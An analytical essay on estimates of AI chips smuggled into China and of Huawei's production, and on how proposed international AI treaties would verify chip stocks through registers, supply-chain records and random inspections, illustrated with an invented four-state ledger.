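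For fiscal year 2026, Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' headquarters instead. The American cloud company's purchases now count as American revenue, wherever it pays for the chips or installs them. This avoids the misleading figure for Singapore, but outsiders can learn less about how much Nvidia invoices there.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have to extrapolate the number of smuggled chips from known cases. Direct counts are very small. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched open government records and, according to Tom's Hardware, tracked 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

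The CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI describes the inputs as probably 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips, close to the published median.

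Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise servers they don't have, or the same server as another seller. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had put their median estimate for 2024 at only 12,500 chips, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. They later raised it elevenfold because of press reports of much larger deals.

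The newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the AI computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range would be most of it.

Epoch AI blended two estimates. The resale estimate follows the CNAS method and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The diversion estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It then subtracts for false or exaggerated allegations and adds for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000.

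Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse, or with a lawful buyer. No court has ruled on either case, so Epoch AI gives a wide range for each.

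In a simplified version of the calculation, varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of the diversion estimate's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's missing ones and all of the rest, and that 80% of this is accurately reported. That leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of diversion is detected, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is 600,000. It would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

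There is very little evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deals. That is reasonable, but a smuggler who sells only once through each shell company would be much harder to catch than a company that cheats on its taxes every year. Epoch AI also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, a stronger claim than its diversion estimate supports.

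ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100, as Epoch AI does. The table gives ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate as Epoch AI reports it.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
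| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates do not independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model, and all three rely on much of the same journalism. If the reporters misjudged the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's blended range may also be too narrow, because averaging two estimates reduces random error but not an error they share.

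CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions more than 1 million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets. This figure isn't comparable with the other figures, since Nvidia could lawfully sell such chips to China for much of the period.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Chinese production is the other large unknown in any estimate of China's stock. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026. The same source estimates American production at 6.89 million, so Huawei would make 0.9% to 2.3% as much. Epoch AI says Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These estimates are consistent and support a firm conclusion that Huawei's output is small compared with American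 output.

They are less helpful for counting China's chips, because the top of the Institute for Progress range is 2.6 times the bottom. At about 2.3 H100s per B300, the range is roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents. Its width, about 225,000, is still much less than the uncertainty about smuggling. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 189,000 to 1.3 million.

Estimates for past years also differ. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. This implies about 300,000 for 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum.

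Such figures can differ because people count different things. A 910C contains two dies, so 300,000 processors need 600,000 working dies. Some of those dies may have come from outside China. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If these were all usable 910C dies, they would be enough for 1 million processors, or more than three years' production at the 2025 rate that Bloomberg's report implies. An estimate of what Chinese factories can make would then be lower than an estimate of what Huawei can assemble.

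A shortage of memory can also limit output, since Huawei could have plenty of dies and still be unable to finish the processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

### Which records would narrow the ranges

Records from any one state would reduce some of these uncertainties and leave others untouched.

| State | Records | What they would narrow | What would stay uncertain |
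|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Export declarations, server build sheets, TSMC's delivery notes | How many AI servers went to Malaysia; how many TSMC dies Huawei could have | Whether the servers stayed; how many dies became processors |
| Singapore | Invoices and shipping instructions | Where products billed in Singapore went first | Resales in other countries |
| Malaysia | Export declarations, receiving logs, data center inspections | The mismatch with China's statistics; Megaspeed's missing chips | Smuggling through other countries |
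| South Korea | Memory makers' delivery notes | How many processors Huawei could make with Korean memory | Chinese memory production |
| United States | Nvidia's sales and serial-number lists | Which chips each first buyer received | Where later buyers took them |
| China | SMIC's production lots, customs declarations, data center logs | Huawei's output and the number of smuggled chips | Undeclared factories and data centers |

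Malaysia could probably make the largest single correction to the smuggling estimates. If inspectors found all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips in Malaysian data centers, the alleged total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. The central estimate in the simplified calculation would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000. But the top of the range would still be eight times the bottom, because inspectors would learn little about how much smuggling goes undetected.

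Malaysian inspectors would also need the suppliers' serial-number lists. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. When an AI server rack turned up in a Shanghai data center, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer.

If every state except China opened its records, a verifier would not have to guess the detection rate. It could add up all the AI chips that companies had sold, subtract those it found outside China, and treat the rest as missing. This method would cover smugglers nobody had suspected, but the count would have to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's total, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. A 1% error in counting chips outside China would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or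 a third of the smuggling estimate.

Public data are far less accurate than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips, which lowered its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The correction was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

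## What proposed AI agreements assume about records

Governments could replace these estimates with declarations if they agreed to count their chips and let others check the count. Researchers have designed several such agreements, explaining in detail what a verifier should look at but writing much less about which governments would have to make companies hand over the records.

### A register in 120 days

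*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest design, a draft treaty with commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban AI training runs above a fixed size. A party could evade the ban by training on chips nobody knows about, so the parties would also have to account for nearly all their AI chips.

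Under Article V, each party has 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. The party must then give the verifier a register listing the clusters' locations and the type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the verifier certifies its destruction.

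This would be close to an ideal chip ledger, except that parties have to give serial numbers or other identifiers only "where available", so a careless or dishonest party could submit little more than quantities.

Under Article VI, the verifier would track new chips from the foundry and the memory plant through packaging and assembly to installation. Any plant that the verifier could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The verifier would normally approve sales between parties and refuse sales to non-parties.

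To find chips that companies have already sold, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. National authorities would get the complete records, while foreign inspectors might only check samples.

Most of the named companies are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments could order them to produce most of these lists. But the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations suggest that the lists would identify the first buyers well, but not the later ones. Distributors' records would help, but many distributors are in transit states. Scher and colleagues recognize that the records don't account for some chips. They estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and they would also monitor repair shops and smuggling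 networks.

The proposal's timetable also conflicts with Article V. Parties are expected to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year. A party with many small clusters could therefore be in breach for months while trying in good faith to comply, and the verifier would struggle to tell it from a party that was stalling.

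### Follow the chips or look for the buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry in which owners list their chips and each chip's location, and update the entries after each sale. Companies along the supply chain would keep chain-of-custody documents recording each transfer and period in storage. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers, compare a random sample with the registry, and install cameras to check that none leave.

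Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up the registry in less than a year if they had political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic.

They also argue that a verifier should track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run among distant sites, so a state might use 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. A government set on cheating could afford this even if it cost 30% more. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide have room for more than 10 megawatts. Most data centers do little or no AI work, and some run classified networks that no government wants to show to foreigners. By contrast, fewer than 20 plants fabricate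 the leading AI chips.

This is a good argument against relying on data center searches, but it makes the verifier more dependent on records. A satellite can photograph a building in Johor without permission, but to follow a chip there, the verifier needs records from companies in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, or a device that reports the chip's location.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus more on what chips are doing. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

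Verifying an agreement includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of scattered chips. Inspectors can attach a tap or a sensor only to a machine they have found, so they would also need some way to compare the chips under observation with the chips in existence. TSMC's and Nvidia's records are the obvious place to start.

An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), lists ten methods, including customs data analysis. It groups this with satellites and financial intelligence as needing little or no access to the suspected state. That is true of published statistics and commercially available shipping data, but not of the export declarations themselves, which a verifier would need to explain a mismatch like the one between Malaysia and China.

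| Design | Records, and who would produce them | States that must take part | What remains if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Registers from governments; sales records from designers, distributors and server makers; monitoring of chip plants | The United States and China, by name; Taiwan through a special arrangement; the rest assumed to follow | A refusal to sell them chips, intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
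| Scher and Thiergart | An owners' registry; custody documents from the supply chain | Framed around a US–China deal; states with chip plants and data centers assumed | Intelligence, and export controls that keep chips in fewer countries |
| Baker and colleagues | Self-reported models, data, code and chip use | The states whose AI use is being checked | Intelligence, with satellite images and open sources as a supplement |
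| Wasil and colleagues | Customs and financial data, among other methods | The host state, for inspections | Methods that need little or no access |

The agreement among these designs is weaker evidence than it might seem, because some of them share authors. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them, and Peter Barnett worked on both the MIRI treaty and the 2024 list. If the authors underrate the transit states, that mistake may well appear in several of the designs.

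### Would other states follow the United States and China?

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The two countries lead the world in AI and have great influence. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on states that refused to join. States would also have a strong reason to join because only parties could normally buy AI chips.

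The United States and China would also have a strong motive to press other states to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both halted, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests, but they don't examine whether joining would suit each state in the supply chain.

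Their case is strongest for countries that want to host data centers, such as Malaysia. But the refusal to sell affects only future chips, and the verifier needs records of chips already delivered. A Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s could keep running them for years without buying more chips or showing anyone its receiving logs.

China's membership would make some of those logs less important. If a server smuggled through Malaysia is now in a Chinese data center, China would have to register it. The verifier could then match its serial numbers with Nvidia's sales list without knowing the route. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China have about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022, so honest registers from both would cover most of it even if no other state joined.

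South Korea and the Netherlands matter as sellers. Article VI restricts what parties may sell to non-parties, but it doesn't expressly stop them from buying from non-parties. If South Korea stayed out, SK Hynix could keep sending memory to packaging plants without giving the verifier access to its records. The parties could refuse memory from unmonitored plants, but two or three companies dominate the market, so refusing would cut off much of the parties' own chip production. Both countries are close to Washington and would probably join anyway, though not for the reason the treaty mainly relies on.

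Taiwan is the hardest case. Scher and colleagues point out that it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the MIRI treaty would place the verifier under a council that, at least at first, would consist of the United States and China. Each could veto the verifier's decisions. Under Article X, the verifier must also pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered. The Chinese government, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, would therefore receive TSMC's production lot records and test results. South Korea might be uneasy too, since its memory makers have Chinese competitors. Article X also requires the verifier to protect commercial secrets, but it is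 hard to see how the verifier could protect them from the two governments entitled to see them.

Negotiators could fix this by giving the United States and China only serial numbers and totals, and letting inspectors read test results in Hsinchu without copying them. China accepted a similar arrangement for sensitive details in audit papers. The two governments would then have to trust the verifier's arithmetic, which the unfiltered sharing was meant to avoid.

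### Whose paperwork to believe

Even complete records don't help if the other side thinks they are false. Scher and colleagues treat sales records as a primary source for foreign verifiers as well as national authorities, reasoning that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents.

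There is a good case for more suspicion. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement, and they warn that a determined forger can fake ordinary serial numbers. A government with that much at stake could tell a company to leave a sale off the list. Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips.

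If the United States wanted to hide 50,000 H100s, Nvidia could delete its record of the sale, but TSMC and the South Korean memory makers would also have to falsify their delivery notes. China might object that Taiwan and South Korea are American partners, so their companies might cooperate. It would be harder for China to raise that objection about tax and customs papers that the companies filed years before anyone proposed an agreement.

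Records of Chinese chips don't have the same protection. When Huawei designs a processor and SMIC makes it, both companies answer to one government, which could alter the records of both. Foreign suppliers' records, such as ASML's service logs, wouldn't show how many chips SMIC had made. The United States would therefore have reason to demand inspectors inside SMIC's plants, while China could learn a good deal about Nvidia's output from records in Taiwan and South Korea. Even with identical access, the two sides might have very different levels of confidence in what they knew about the other's output.

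Inspectors can catch false entries in a register by checking a small random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of *n* entries has about a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one. For 300 entries that chance is 95%, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or a million. Inspectors still have to check the chip itself to recognize a false entry.

Sampling entries from a party's list of chips can't reveal chips that were left off it. If a party leaves out 50,000 chips and describes the rest truthfully, every sampled entry will be correct. To find an omission, the verifier needs a second list from another source, such as a foundry's delivery notes. Business records are therefore most useful for checking records kept by other businesses, and if a state stays outside the agreement, the verifier may be unable to get the only second list.

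### Substitutes for missing records

If a verifier cannot get records from whoever holds them, it can sometimes look for the chips themselves. Most of the reliable ways to do this require permission from the country where the chips are.

| Substitute | What it can establish | Does the host state have to agree? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Which chips are in a building on a certain day | Yes | The chips can leave the next day |
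| Cameras and checks at the gates | Whether chips leave | Yes | Every site needs them |
| Location checks built into new chips | Roughly where a chip is | Not if the maker builds them in, but the host can have them blocked | Somebody may steal the chip's secret key |
| Location devices added to old chips | Roughly where a chip is | Yes, because inspectors must handle the chips | Inspectors must find the chips first |
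| Satellite images | Large buildings, power lines and waste heat | No | They seldom distinguish AI chips from other computers |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden chips and false declarations | No, but the host can punish them | Nobody may come forward |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of that server. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen. It signs its answer with a secret key to prove its identity. If smugglers extracted the key, a cheap computer in Johor could answer in the chip's place.

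Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such checks would take two to four years, and they doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a state. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on secure on-chip controls by 2025 and expected another two to five years of development. An update could add location tracking to some older chips sooner, but owners could decline to install it, as the owner of a smuggled chip presumably would.

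The United States could make location checks a condition of sale without asking Malaysia. Malaysia could still order its operators to disconnect the chips from the servers that test them. The verifier would see that the chips had stopped responding but would not know whether they had gone to China or were still in the same rack.

Satellites can find data centers without a state's consent, but only large ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Singapore's 917 servers would probably have fallen below that size even in one building, so a satellite might have missed them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or always from ordinary industrial buildings. Even if the images locate a possible site, the verifier still has to get inside.

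For undeclared sites, the MIRI treaty provides challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits prompted by a suspicion. The party must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Each party can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council must approve every one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil or an ally's. A veto would look suspicious, but other parties still wouldn't know how many chips were in the building.

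A non-party has no duty to give the verifier access. Scher and colleagues encourage parties to monitor such states with their own intelligence services, and would allow sanctions, sabotage or military strikes on credible evidence of a forbidden project. Those measures are far too drastic for an ordinary gap in the records, such as a missing receiving log, so the verifier would have few options besides requesting the record or threatening to stop chip sales.

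### From a dialogue to a register

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Scher and colleagues sketch one way that talks between the two could lead to their treaty, in a plan of several stages that they call hypothetical:

- **Stage one:** The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Both governments start tracking chips at home and abroad, and declare a limited part of what they find.
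- **Stage two:** They exchange confidential reports once a year on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of data centers. Other countries begin to disclose voluntarily how many large data centers they have.
- **Stage three:** They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
- **Stage four:** The treaty takes effect, with its registers, serial numbers and controls on transfers.

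Under this plan, companies' transfer records would be used internationally only at a late stage. The reports in stage two would give a verifier totals for each site, which the other government could compare with satellite images and its own intelligence. These reports would not let it trace a particular chip from Nvidia to a rack in Hangzhou.

The order makes sense for building trust, because a government will more readily reveal where its data centers are than let foreigners read its companies' invoices. But it puts evidence at risk, because the talks could easily still be in stage one in late 2027, when American exporters' duty to keep their earliest H100 records begins to expire.

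## How a missing state widens the count

The designers of these agreements mostly assume that the states with the chips and the records will join. The small chip ledger below lets us work out what happens if one of them doesn't. Its numbers are all invented and are in millions of H100-equivalents.

### A ledger with four states

At the end of each year, the verifier works out what every state should have:

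> chips held = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Retirements are chips that have broken or that their owners have scrapped. The producers report making 10 million chips, 6 million before the year began and 4 million during it.

| State | Opening stock | Production | Imports | Exports | Retirements | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main producer | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
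| Second producer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Transit state | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Destination | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

The two producers sell 1.5 million chips to the transit state and 0.5 million directly to the destination. The transit state resells another 0.5 million to the destination, which also makes a few chips of its own. Across all four states, imports and exports cancel out, so the total depends only on how many chips companies have made and retired.

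Inspectors then compare the calculated holdings with a physical count. Nuclear inspectors make the same comparison and call any difference "material unaccounted for". According to the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, plants that process nuclear material in bulk should expect a small difference because measurements are inexact. Where inspectors count separate items, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Chips are separate items, so a verifier shouldn't accept measurement error as an explanation.

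A mistake in the opening stock carries over into every later year, so that count needs particular care. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if a verifier tracks all new chips, it only has to search for existing ones when the agreement begins. That search could be difficult. The paper finds that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be linked to an owner through public data, and that perhaps a million are unaccounted for.

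### The transit state stays out

If the transit state doesn't join, the sellers' papers still show 1.5 million chips entering it, but the verifier loses the state's receiving logs, export declarations and scrapping records. Suppose the verifier can locate 0.9 million of the chips there by other means, such as company reports and satellite images. The other 0.6 million could be anywhere, including a building the satellites missed, a scrapyard or a party's secret data center.

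In the full ledger, 0.5 million of these chips are in the destination state and 0.1 million are in the scrapyard. The destination state is still a party to the agreement, so it must declare its imports. If it declares them honestly, inspectors can match the serial numbers with the producers' sales lists, and the gap falls to 0.1 million. If it leaves out the 0.5 million, the verifier has no export record from the transit state to check the declaration against.

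The verifier still knows that companies have made 10 million chips. It just doesn't know where some of them are.

### A producer stays out

If the second producer stays out, none of the 1.5 million chips it has made will have a seller's entry. Buyers' import records show 0.4 million of them, and outside observers can place another 0.9 million inside the country, which gives a minimum of 1.3 million.

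The verifier has to rely on an outside estimate for the maximum. If that estimate were as uncertain as the one for Huawei's 2026 output, whose top is 2.6 times its bottom, it would run from about 0.9 million to 2.4 million chips. The verifier has already found 1.3 million, which rules out the lower part of the range, but up to 1.1 million more could be in unknown locations. In the full ledger only 0.2 million are out of sight, but the verifier cannot know that.

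The world total is now uncertain too. The verifier can only say that companies have made between 9.8 million and 10.9 million chips, rather than 10 million.

### The destination stays out

If the destination is the missing state, the sellers' and resellers' records still show 2.3 million chips delivered to it, 1.3 million in earlier years and 1 million this year. Its own production is known only from an outside estimate of 0.1 million to 0.3 million, so it may have had as many as 2.6 million chips. If observers can locate 2.1 million of them, up to 0.5 million are unaccounted for. Some of those may have broken, and the destination may have resold others.

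Here the verifier can reasonably fall back on assuming that the destination still has every chip it ever received. The assumption works less well for a transit state, whose companies make their money by passing chips on.

### Which absence is worst?

The first column of figures in this table gives the results so far, and each of the other two changes one assumption. All figures are the largest number of chips, in millions, that could be anywhere.

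| Missing state | Original assumptions | Parties supply all the second producer's memory | Observers can place only 15% of the chips in the missing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second producer | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Transit state | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Destination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Under the original assumptions, losing the producer state is clearly the worst. Losing the transit state is second worst, but the difference between that and losing the destination state is too small to mean much because the numbers are invented.

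The producer's absence widens the count least if its memory comes from companies in states that have joined the agreement. If those companies' delivery notes show 8 million memory stacks, and each chip uses five, the producer can't have made more than 1.6 million chips, so the verifier no longer needs the estimate of 2.4 million. If the producer makes its own memory, its absence would still widen the count most.

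The last column reflects how little outsiders may be able to see. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's search for leading data centers, which covered only large sites, found facilities holding 15% of the world's chips. If a verifier did no better, the destination would become the largest gap because it has the most chips. But most of those 2.2 million chips would probably still be in the destination, so the producer might remain the bigger worry.

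The destination could also overtake the others by building factories. If its production rose from 0.2 million chips a year to 1 million, it would count as a producer, and an equally uncertain estimate of its production would run from about 0.6 million to 1.6 million.

### Why both sides should report

Two states report every cross-border sale, one as an export and the other as an import. Each state alone reports its own opening stock, production and retirements, so those figures are easier to falsify.

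Suppose the main producer wants to keep 100,000 chips in a secret data center. It could record them as exports to the transit state. If the transit state is a party, its import list will be 100,000 chips short of the sellers' lists, and the verifier will ask why. To avoid this, the main producer would have to persuade the transit state to file a false import record. The transit state would then have to explain where the chips were whenever inspectors asked to see them.

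A party to the agreement can claim to have sold chips to a transit state when the chips never left its own territory. This false export is much harder to disprove if the transit state is outside the agreement, so a non-party makes the parties' own figures less reliable.

A mismatch doesn't reveal which side lied. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that the most recent holder be responsible for wafers and dies that go missing between factories. The same rule could apply to finished chips, so that an exporter is responsible for them until a buyer in another party to the agreement confirms their arrival. Chips sold to a non-party would then remain the exporter's responsibility. Sellers would dislike this, but it would remove the benefit of reporting fake exports.

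Two-sided reporting also depends on the two sides having different interests. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the seller's staff and the buyer shared an interest. Two allied governments could likewise agree to report the same false number.

Retirements need a different kind of check, in which the verifier sees the dead chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its safeguards glossary that operators can use unverified losses and discards to make their accounts balance. A data center could similarly report that 20,000 working chips had burned out, then sell them.

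### Fifty-nine checks

Someone can also remove a chip and leave the register unchanged. The records will still match one another, so inspectors can only find the loss by looking in the rack.

Random sampling works for missing chips as it does for false entries. If a fraction *f* of the recorded chips is absent, *n* random checks give:

> chance of finding at least one absence = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the recorded chips are absent, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one absent chip. Shavit expects that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so 59 would take about three weeks.

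A state outside the agreement allows no checks, so *n* = 0 and the chance of detecting that a chip is missing is zero, even if every chip in the register is gone.

The IAEA uses a version of this formula that accounts for the size of the stock. It gives 46 checks for a site with 100 chips, five of them missing, and 60 for a very large stock with the same share missing. Checking a fixed percentage of chips would be a mistake. A 2% sample at a site with 1,000 chips is only 20 checks, which would have about a 64% chance of finding a missing chip if 5% were missing. For a million chips, 2% would be 20,000 checks, far more than inspectors needed.

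Finding none missing in a sample of 59 chips supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of all the chips are missing. In the invented ledger, 5% would be 480,000 chips, enough for several very large data centers. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for finding pests in traded plants, likewise says that finding no pests in a sample doesn't prove the whole consignment is free of them.

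The verifier needs more checks to catch smaller thefts. Finding 10,000 missing chips among the ledger's 9.6 million with a 90% chance would take about 2,200 checks. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers a deliberately extreme case of 2.5 billion chips, with 10,000 to 100,000 of them used for a violation. Inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. He estimates that the IAEA checks roughly 140,000 items a year in inventories alone, so at least the lower figure is not absurd.

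The simple formula also assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. The International Plant Protection Convention advises against assuming perfect detection and gives 80% as an example of a lower rate. At 80%, the verifier would need 74 checks instead of 59, and possibly many more if the racks contained convincing replicas.

The checks must also be independent. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so checking all 64 chips in eight servers amounts to only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, inspectors who do this have about a 34% chance of noticing. They should instead draw 59 servers at random from the full list, without letting the data center choose any of them.

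### A 5% undercount under a 90% cut

The verifier's mistakes matter more if the agreement requires states to destroy chips. Suppose each state must destroy 90% of its stock, and the verifier misses 5% of one state's chips. Of every 100 chips, the verifier counts 95. The state destroys 85.5 of those and keeps the other 9.5, plus the five that nobody counted. It ends up with 14.5 chips, 45% more than the 10 it was supposed to keep.

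For an undercount *u* and a cut *c*, the remaining share is (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) + *u*. The next table keeps the undercount at 5% and varies the cut.

| Required cut | Chips that should remain, of 100 | Chips that do remain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 5% |
| 75% | 25 | 28.75 | 15% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.5 | 45% |
| 99% | 1 | 5.95 | 495% |

In an online forum exchange about a deal in which the United States and China would each destroy some of their chips, one participant argued that destruction is easier to verify than how a state uses its chips. He thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, and that this would be enough for a minimal deal. Another participant replied that if a 90% cut missed 5% of the original stock, 15% would remain instead of 10%, which is 50% more than intended.

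The reply is slightly wrong for a percentage cut, because the state may keep only 10% of the 95 chips counted. It would be exactly right if the agreement let the state keep ten declared chips. The reply is right in either case that deeper cuts need better counts. For a 50% cut, though, the first participant seems right that a 5% error is tolerable.

According to the reply, the error was also unlikely to be as small as 5%, since published estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by 50%. If a state really had 150 chips for every 100 counted, a 90% cut to the counted chips would leave it with 60, four times the 15 intended. The size of China's whole stock is probably less uncertain, because it includes imported chips that sellers recorded.

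A gap that is small worldwide can also be large for one state. Suppose the transit state stays out and the destination hides the 0.5 million chips it bought there. Those chips are about 5% of the world's stock but 21% of the destination's 2.4 million. After a 90% cut to its declared chips, the destination would have 0.69 million chips instead of 0.24 million, nearly three times its allowance.

### Assumptions that would break the model

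The ledger assumes the sellers' records are accurate. If a seller in a party state leaves out a sale, the count of 1.5 million chips entering the transit state is too low, and so is the maximum of 0.6 million chips whose location is unknown. That maximum also depends on observers correctly identifying 0.9 million chips from outside. They could easily mistake a hall of ordinary servers for AI chips, which would make the true number of missing chips larger.

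All the counts must refer to the same date. If the main producer reports on 31 December and the destination on 31 January, chips shipped in January could appear in both inventories. A dishonest owner could also move chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors recorded serial numbers and visited the sites at the same time.

Recording chips in H100-equivalents causes a further problem, because inspectors count chips rather than computing power. A B200 has about as much computing power as 2.3 H100s. If a register listed 95 H100s and five B200s, and the B200s were missing, 5% of the chips would be gone but about 11% of the computing power. The verifier should sample the more powerful chips more heavily.

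The model also assumes that a non-party gives the verifier nothing, but a government might refuse to sign and still allow some visits or let its companies share their sales lists. Even 59 honest random checks in the transit state would be far better than none.

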